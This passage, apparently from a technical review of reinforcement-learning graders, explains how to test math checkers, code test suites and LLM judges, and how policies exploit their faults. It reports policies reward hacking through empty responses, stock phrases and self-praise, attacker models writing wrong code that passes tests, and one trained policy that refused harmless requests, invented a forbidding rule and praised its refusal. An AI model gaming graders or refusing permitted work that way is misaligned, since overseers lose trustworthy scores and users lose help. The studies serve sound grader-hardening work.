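| math-verify, reading mathematical typesetting | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so a developer has to test the exact configuration that will run during training.

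For the typesetting configuration, 93.0% of the wrong rejections involved spaces or punctuation. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text, not difficult mathematics. That conclusion depends partly on the mix of test cases, because about half of the altered answers differed from the original only in spaces or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those answers and 37.5% of the altered sets. If a policy often has to answer with a set, the wrong rejections of sets will matter just as much. Because the acceptance rates in the table also depend on the mix of test cases, they don't estimate how often each checker would reject correct answers in training.

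The three-step checker accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on the rest, including all of the sets and unreduced fractions. Testers should count crashes separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would seem to have rejected them all.

The same checker also accepted some wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01% of the reference answer $r$:

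$$|x - r| \le 0.0001\,|r|$$

For a reference of 500, the allowed difference is 0.05, so 501 fails. For a reference of 10,000, it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. A test using only references below 10,000 would therefore have found no false positives among these answers. The overall false-positive rate on them was 16.0% because 16% of the references were 10,000 or more.

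### Compare a loose grader with a strict one

A developer with many outputs and few labels can choose which outputs to read by running a loose grader and a strict grader on all of them. If the loose grader accepts an output and the strict one rejects it, one of them is wrong, and a person can read the output to find out which. This method doesn't reveal wrong outputs that both graders accept.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested this method on graders with known faults. Ray planted the faults deliberately, choosing mistakes that a programmer might plausibly make, and wrote a strict version of each grader for comparison. There were three kinds:

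- The mathematics checker took the first number it found as the answer, even if the policy later gave a different one.
- The tool-call checker examined requests to a program, such as one that sends emails. It made sure that the required fields were present but not that their contents were right.
- The code checker ran only the tests that the policy could see, and also accepted a program that merely printed the expected text.

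Ray then generated outputs to expose such mistakes. Because each output came from a deliberate alteration, Ray knew whether it was correct. Over ten runs, the faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them.

Adding one check at a time showed which repairs mattered most:

| Grader | Checks, in the order added | Wrong outputs accepted |
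|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (120 wrong outputs) | None | 100 |
| | Require a marked final answer | 28 |
| | Reject contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | Require close numerical agreement | 0 |
| Tool calls (500) | Required fields only | 437 |
| | Correct tool | 374 |
| | Correct contents | 187 |
| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No repeated fields | 62 |
| | Nothing outside the request | 0 |
| Code (100) | Visible tests or printed text | 55 |
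| | Require a returned value | 26 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 |

The order in which repairs are added affects how useful each one appears. Rejecting contradictory answers removed no errors here, but it might have removed some if Ray had added that rule before requiring a marked final answer.

The study shows that the comparison can locate a fault and confirm a repair, but its error rates don't measure how common such faults are. Ray wrote the faulty graders, the strict graders and the test outputs, so the strict graders' perfect record is unsurprising.

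It also shows how easily a search can find such faults. A simple program tried outputs from a fixed pool and received only the reward as feedback. Within two tries, it found a wrong output that passed in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. Ray also let two basic learning algorithms choose from a pool of outputs. With the faulty mathematics grader, they reached an average reward of about 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 15% to 17% of their choices. Ray did not train a language model, which would have to produce such outputs instead of choosing them from a list.

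Ray then ran part of the test on math-verify, an existing program, using 100 mathematics outputs. It accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number in a sentence, but not as a marked final answer. A developer who doesn't require a marked answer might not consider these acceptances errors.

A stricter checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted the 40 correct outputs and nothing else. It could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify, but the 24 it couldn't read were all wrong. In training, a policy might write a correct answer in a format the checker can't read and get no reward. Xin's audit suggests this could happen often, since math-verify's plain-expression setting rejected 46% of equivalent answers. DeepSeek reduced the problem by telling the policy which format to use.

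A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. The test therefore did not measure whether jsonschema would catch a readable call with the wrong contents.

### Add tests to a test suite

A test suite has gaps where no test checks something the task requires. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, filled some of these gaps in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. For each task, they asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs, then altered these automatically to make about 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They used a reference solution to get the right output for each input. For about half of the tasks, they also wrote rules to exclude inputs the program was never meant to handle.

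The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong. The original tests also missed an error in a ChatGPT program, for example, that was supposed to return a sorted list but sorted the items and then converted them to a form that doesn't preserve order.

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found errors in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, one of which rejected the valid date 31 December 1999. If they had not corrected it, the new tests would have rejected programs that handled the date properly.

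Most of the added tests were unnecessary. A selection averaging 16 tests per task gave GPT-4 a pass rate of 78.0%, close to the 76.2% from the full set. Some of these tests were chosen because they caught other models' wrong programs, without using GPT-4's own, so those models' mistakes were a good guide to GPT-4's.

That may be less true of longer tasks. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 AI agent attempts that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks. For each attempt, a model read the task, looked for requirements that the agent might have missed, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it. A second model then checked that the test covered something the task required.

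By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, to 53.6% on a benchmark with only 28 passing attempts.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried writing extra tests before seeing any attempts. An existing tool for this caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected, and their own version caught 13.4%. When they instead examined a few attempts per task and reused the resulting tests on the others, they caught 72.4%, at about 15% of the cost of the full audit. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the attempts that this method rejected. A test written for one agent's mistake may penalise another agent for a choice that the task left open.

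Checking every suite takes a lot of resources, so developers may want to start with the weakest ones. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 16 sample programs per task are enough to identify them.

### Search for wrong outputs that pass

The most direct test is to try to fool the grader. A tester asks a model, often called an attacker, to produce wrong outputs that pass, then checks that they are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and wrote up to three code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

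Rajan ran each passing change alongside the correct fix on 6 to 12 inputs, and counted the task as vulnerable if the two behaved differently on any input.

| Attacker | Vulnerable tasks | Difference on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs that the report doesn't mention. The rates depend heavily on the attacker, so a vulnerability rate means little unless the tester names the attacking model and states what information it had. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the figures are a poor guide to the whole benchmark.

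An earlier version of the paper gave the first rate as 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of 28.5%. The newer figure is lower because the paper now compares passing changes with the correct fix. Sonnet 4's changes passed on 14 tasks, but on three of them only because the attacker had written the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the fix, 31% of its passing changes that were supposed to be wrong matched it. A tester who skips this comparison will blame the tests for accepting correct work.

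An attack doesn't show whether policies actually produce the wrong answers a grader would accept. Rajan therefore also examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the agent's code behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong. The remaining differences were harmless or unclear. In a second training set, the share judged wrong was 5.4%.

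The 57.8% is the share of tasks on which an attacker can pass with different behaviour, and the 6.9% is the share of accepted attempts that were wrong. None of these percentages is a false-positive rate. To calculate that rate, a developer would also need to know how many wrong attempts the tests rejected.

Studies can disagree widely about how many accepted outputs are wrong. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks in the *TestJack* audit, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%), although 542 (about 40%) differed from the reference on something the task stated. Rajan counted an attempt as wrong only if three separate model reviews agreed, and describes the result as a lower bound. The two studies also used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how they decided which differences were errors. Models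 made all of Rajan's final judgements, so having programmers review a sample would help to resolve the disagreement.

Repairing a weakness in a grader is harder than finding one. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong changes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix, so adding them would have made the grader reject correct work. In one run, an LLM judge concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Running every new test on both the correct and the wrong code catches both problems. With this check, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in training data. A founder of a company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that protecting a grader against exploits takes many rounds of this kind of work.

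Simple alterations to correct outputs can reveal grader faults that a search for exploits misses. Rajan corrupted correct outputs for a set of scientific tasks in known ways, such as rescaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong output. An AI agent with up to an hour per task had tried to cheat four of those five and failed every time. The agent was looking for a shortcut, whereas the altered outputs tested whether the grader examined every part of the result closely enough.

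### Find the rubric items that judges dispute

LLM judges need harder cases too, and disagreement between judges is one way to find them. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 3,486 decisions about whether an answer meets one rubric item. Four judges first marked each answer against its whole rubric, and Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered the disputed items one at a time. Items on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues put an item in the hard set if these two agreed and dropped it otherwise.

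They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on items that an answer meets and its accuracy on items that it doesn't. This converts directly to J:

$$J = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy | J, easy | Balanced accuracy, hard | J, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 0.79 | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 0.74 | 70.2% | 0.40 |
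| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 0.80 | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.69 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on the easy items but 12 points apart on the hard ones. A developer who tested them only on easy items would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

Balanced accuracy among the 12 judges that marked the hard set ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. The ranking probably favours o3, since o3 helped to write the labels. The labels are also imperfect, since the same labelling procedure matched the human verdict 85.4% of the time on a separate set of disputed items that people had labelled. If the hard set's labels are about as accurate, a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85%. The scores also can't be used to estimate a judge's error rate on ordinary items, because Pan and colleagues chose difficult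 ones.

Sorting the items by type shows that judges have different weaknesses. On items about the order of an answer's contents, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. A developer using GPT-4o could switch judges for those items or check the order with a program. Grading one item at a time instead of the whole rubric at once raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% on a sample of easy and hard items.

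All of these items concern ordinary answers from language models, so they don't test how a judge handles an answer with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave judges a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Such answers are always wrong, so a developer can add hundreds of them to a test without asking anyone to label them.

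## Why do new edge cases appear as the model trains?

Developers usually measure a grader's error rates on outputs the policy produced before training. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that the grader scores too highly. Even if the grader stays the same and would make the same mistakes on the old outputs, it now grades a different mix, with more of the kinds it overrates.

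Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers to the bicarbonate question, but accepts every answer that consists only of a claim to meet the rubric. With invented numbers, its false-positive rate could change like this:

| 1,000 wrong answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong answers | 990 | 700 |
| Bare claims to meet the rubric | 10 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 30 | 314 |
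| **False-positive rate** | **3%** | **31%** |

In general, if a share $s_k$ of the wrong outputs are of kind $k$, and the grader accepts a fraction $f_k$ of that kind, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sum_k s_k f_k$$

Training can raise the grader's overall error rate by changing how often the policy produces each kind of answer, even if the error rate $f_k$ on each kind $k$ stays the same. A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of answer, so the developer might discover the grader's weakness on it only after the policy has begun to use that weakness.

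### The score can keep rising after quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Human labels are expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. When they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

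$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the time the policy has moved about 2.7 times as far as that, the whole improvement is gone.

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise alone wouldn't produce the fall. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, outputs with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

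### Which weakness does a policy find first?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in a grader and measured how long a small policy, Qwen3-4B, took to exploit them. The reward was a judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. They defined the start of exploitation as the step by which scores with and without the bonus had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

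| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
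| HealthBench | A particular format | – | not seen |
| Following instructions | Phrases of blessing | – | not seen |

The odds ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in outputs that did the task well than in those that didn't. Features with low ratios took longest to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces both together. Six runs are weak evidence for that explanation, but the timing matters whatever the cause. A test at step 60 would have found no exploitation in any run, and a test at step 200 would have missed half the cases.

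The two weaknesses that the policy never exploited may have required outputs that it hardly ever wrote. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of rarity directly. They studied judges of mathematics answers that sometimes accept empty responses, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, they calculated the number of rewarded responses to expect per training step, which they call its *exposure*:

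$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in their runs), and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the pattern. If a pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 6.1. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7.

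The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. A developer who ranks a grader's weaknesses should therefore also measure how often the policy produces each pattern.

The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning the policy on examples, about a quarter of which contained a pattern. They later planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure still predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

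Even after one pattern fills most of the outputs, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted patterns. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first exploited pattern, the policy exploited a different one, 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked grading errors that arose naturally during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they identified the rubric items that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

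| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The number of wrong credits grew along with these shares. The shares alone don't show that growth, because they are not false-positive rates and could rise just because real improvements were running out. If 64 of 164 new credits are wrong, the share is 39%, but with the same 64 wrong credits and only 34 correct ones, it is 65%. On HealthBench, an outside test, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still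 rising at the last checkpoint. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and the researchers grouped them into three kinds of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement. On the bicarbonate rubric, it might credit item 5 to an answer that uses the patient's weight but not his blood values.
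- In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, such as reading an explanation into "bicarbonate should be given cautiously".
- In 29%, it accepted something related but too vague or different, such as any remark about dosing for item 2.

The proportions of the three kinds of mistakes barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. A developer can therefore write test cases for all three kinds before training starts. But the categories are broad, so a new phrase that triggers an old kind of mistake would not show up as a change in the proportions.

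*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points, so Claude was not just stricter by a constant amount.

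Yang and colleagues left out a random half of each rubric's items at every step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. The decline on science questions then shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points, which fits the idea that the policy learns shortcuts because the same weaknesses repeatedly earn it points.

### Better policies make mistakes that are harder to spot

As a policy becomes more capable, its errors can also become harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. Weaker models more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves,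 while stronger ones tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so the judge can have a higher false-positive rate on its solutions without rewarding more wrong answers. If Llama solved 40% of the problems and Qwen3-32B solved 80%, the wrong solutions that the judge accepted would make up 19% of Llama's output and 17% of Qwen's.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, so their results don't show how quickly one policy's mistakes become harder to spot during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a fixed reward model for reasoning steps became less accurate as training went on. Either the policy's greater skill or a shift towards outputs that the reward model overrated could explain the decline. However, grader errors did not grow in an experiment with incomplete test suites, which the next section covers.

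### A better grader can't repair the rubric

A policy can also get worse when the judge applies every rubric item correctly but the rubric leaves something out. For example, none of the five bicarbonate items penalises dubious medical advice, so a policy could add a page of it to answer A and still earn the full reward of 1.00.

To separate this problem from grading errors, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric. The panel's three models chose between answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate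 (−0.85).

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or for avoiding something. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

The way a grader combines items can cause similar harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small policy's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a set of physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the training items so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every item in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss.

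Points for easy items can make up for a failure on the one that matters most, as when answer B outscored answer C. The researchers also showed that a developer can detect this before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

| Fault | How to find it | What to repair |
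|---|---|---|
| The grader misapplies an item | Have experts or stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same outputs | The grader |
| The rubric omits something | Have them compare the outputs without the rubric | The list of items |
| Easy items outweigh essential ones | Edit answers and see how the reward changes | The weights or grouping |

Developers can make the last two repairs before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026), for instance, is a method for repairing defective rubrics at that stage.

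### Grade outputs from successive checkpoints

Because the mix of outputs changes during training, a developer has to keep repeating the test with new outputs. Even a fairly small sample can reveal a spreading weakness. If 0.3% of the policy's outputs have a faulty pattern, a random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Once the share reaches 5%, the chance is over 99%. Reading the highest-scoring outputs and the newly credited items also helps, because overrated work is most likely to be there.

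Comparing early outputs with late ones helps reveal exploitation, because a stock phrase can look harmless in a single answer. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched the training logs for such changes without knowing which feature earned the bonus. The agent's best version dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately detected nothing in three of the runs.

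### Keep a second standard outside training

A second judge can reveal errors in the first only if it doesn't make the same ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as their standard. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained policies against those judges. Some judges scored responses immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

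The second standard worked for policies trained with the judges that scored immediately, because their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell even as their own judges came to give them almost perfect scores. Policies trained with the reasoning judges eventually scored highly with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this.

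The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict these outputs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the reasoning judge that led to them, and 0.88 for the largest of the judges that scored without reasoning first.

The standard, gpt-oss-120b, wasn't independent, because the reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies trained with those judges fooled only those judges. But even an independent judge may be fooled. The policy that refused harmless requests also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, which were judged by GPT-4.1, a model that had no part in the training.

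Adding more judges may not help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that doubts shared by several judges turned into refusals in the trained model, even when a jury of judges supplied the reward. Judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric. One chose the untrained policy's answer in 1% of pairs, and the other did so in 90%. People therefore need to read some outputs from each checkpoint, including ones that every judge scored highly.

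### Add new failures to the test set

When a checkpoint reveals a new kind of error, the developer can add examples to the test set and repair the grader. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues show why the next step is to test again with new outputs, since the policy may move to another weakness. If the grader is a reward model, the developer can also label the new outputs and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final true score by

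$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement of a single round, measured at the distance where the single round would peak. The paper did not test this, and the calculation assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

As with other hard cases, developers should keep the added failures separate from the random samples they use to estimate error rates.

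## What does each kind of grader error do to training?

Studies of grader errors seem to contradict one another. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted the grades for a fifth of rollout groups, and the policy still scored within one percentage point of one trained on correct grades. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found losses of 8.5 to 10 points when every answer in the key was wrong. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, one planted fault left a policy with 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%.

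The effect of grader errors on training depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they keep rewarding the same kind of wrong output, because the policy can then learn to produce it.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $r$ be the reward an output deserves (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and $\tilde r$ the reward the grader gives it. If the grader's errors are random, every wrong output passes with probability $f_+$, the false-positive rate, and every correct one with probability $1 - f_-$, where $f_-$ is the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi combine the two cases in one formula for the expected reward:

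$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = f_+ + (1 - f_+ - f_-)\,r = f_+ + J\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If $\bar r$ is the mean reward the group deserves, the expected result is

$$(f_+ + J\,r) - (f_+ + J\,\bar r) = J\,(r - \bar r)$$

The first term drops out because it adds the same amount to every rollout's expected reward. The remaining signal is that of a perfect grader multiplied by $J$. For example, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, a wrong rollout earns 0.2 on average and a correct one earns 0.9, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1.

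GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which grader errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct rollouts then exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$. If three in eight rollouts are correct, this gap is 2.07 with a perfect grader and 1.40 with the grader in the example.

A single group can look much worse than these averages. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight rollouts, three of them correct, when the grader makes no error, one false positive or one false negative.

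| Rollout | No errors | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Correct, rejected | – | – | −0.58 |
| Wrong, accepted | – | +1.00 | – |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The false positive lowers the advantage of the three correct rollouts from 1.29 to 1.00 and gives the wrong rollout the same 1.00, so training on this group reinforces the wrong rollout as much as each correct one. If the errors are random, though, training favors correct rollouts over many groups, because correct rollouts benefit in most groups while the errors benefit different kinds of wrong rollouts each time.

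### Learning reverses when J is negative

Rad and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of training. If $p$ is the share of the policy's outputs on a task that are wrong, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in the simplest version

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. Wrong outputs die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones has a $J$ of −0.1, so a policy trained with it would get worse the longer it trained.

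Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

According to the model, random grader errors with a positive $J$ change the speed of learning but not its final result. With a $J$ of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. This estimate is too low late in training if the grader has false negatives. Under the model's equations, halving the remaining errors then requires doubling the number of steps, compared with multiplying it by about 1.4 under a perfect grader.

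Developers have limited budgets, so slower learning usually means a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, a policy trained with a $J$ of 0.3 solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. A policy trained with clean rewards solved 20.8%.

Some policies collapse at much lower rates of grader error than the formula predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that inverted the rewards for some of its mathematics questions. Inverting 40% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 3.8 points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

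### Errors on whole groups and on single rollouts

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with 16 rollouts per problem. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they either inverted every test result for all 16 rollouts for a problem or left them all unchanged, then evaluated the policy on 90 other problems with correct tests.

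| Share of groups inverted | Best score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | – |
| 10% | 0.894 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.896 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.880 | −2.1 |
| 40% | 0.817 | −8.3 |
| 50% | 0.599 | −30.1 |

When they instead compared the policies at two fixed points late in training, the loss was again less than one point at rates up to 20%. But each setting had only three to six runs, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

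Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)\,A + q\,(-A) = (1-2q)\,A$$

where $A$ is the correct advantage. At 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal, in the right direction. At 50%, the test results cancel out completely. The policy still improved on its starting score of 0.487, probably because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for failing to write a code block.

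Errors on individual rollouts did more harm than errors on whole groups. Inverting the results of 10% of rollouts, chosen independently, gave a best score of 0.864, and inverting 10% of individual test results gave 0.854. Each figure comes from two runs. $J$ is 0.8 in both cases, the same as when 10% of whole groups are inverted, so $J$ can't explain why individual errors did more harm.

Groups in which every rollout should get the same grade probably explain part of it. If all 16 programs fail and the grader inverts every grade in the group, all 16 pass, and no rollout has an advantage. If the grader instead inverts each grade independently with 10% probability, it creates a false difference in 81% of such groups, and the policy trains on that difference.

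Real graders' errors cluster by task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which errors on eight rollouts of the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, although differences in task difficulty may explain some of this. These clusters are only partly like the ones in the main experiment, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, while a checker that can't read a certain answer format fails in the same way every time.

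Plesner and colleagues also tried two LLM judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy's score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a lower share of the programs accepted by the 4-billion-parameter judge were correct. This is weak evidence because each judge was used in only one run, but it is what a learnable false positive would produce.

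### Systematic errors can stall or destroy training

Egashira and colleagues introduced such errors one at a time. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, then tested them on 500 new problems with a perfect grader. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct.

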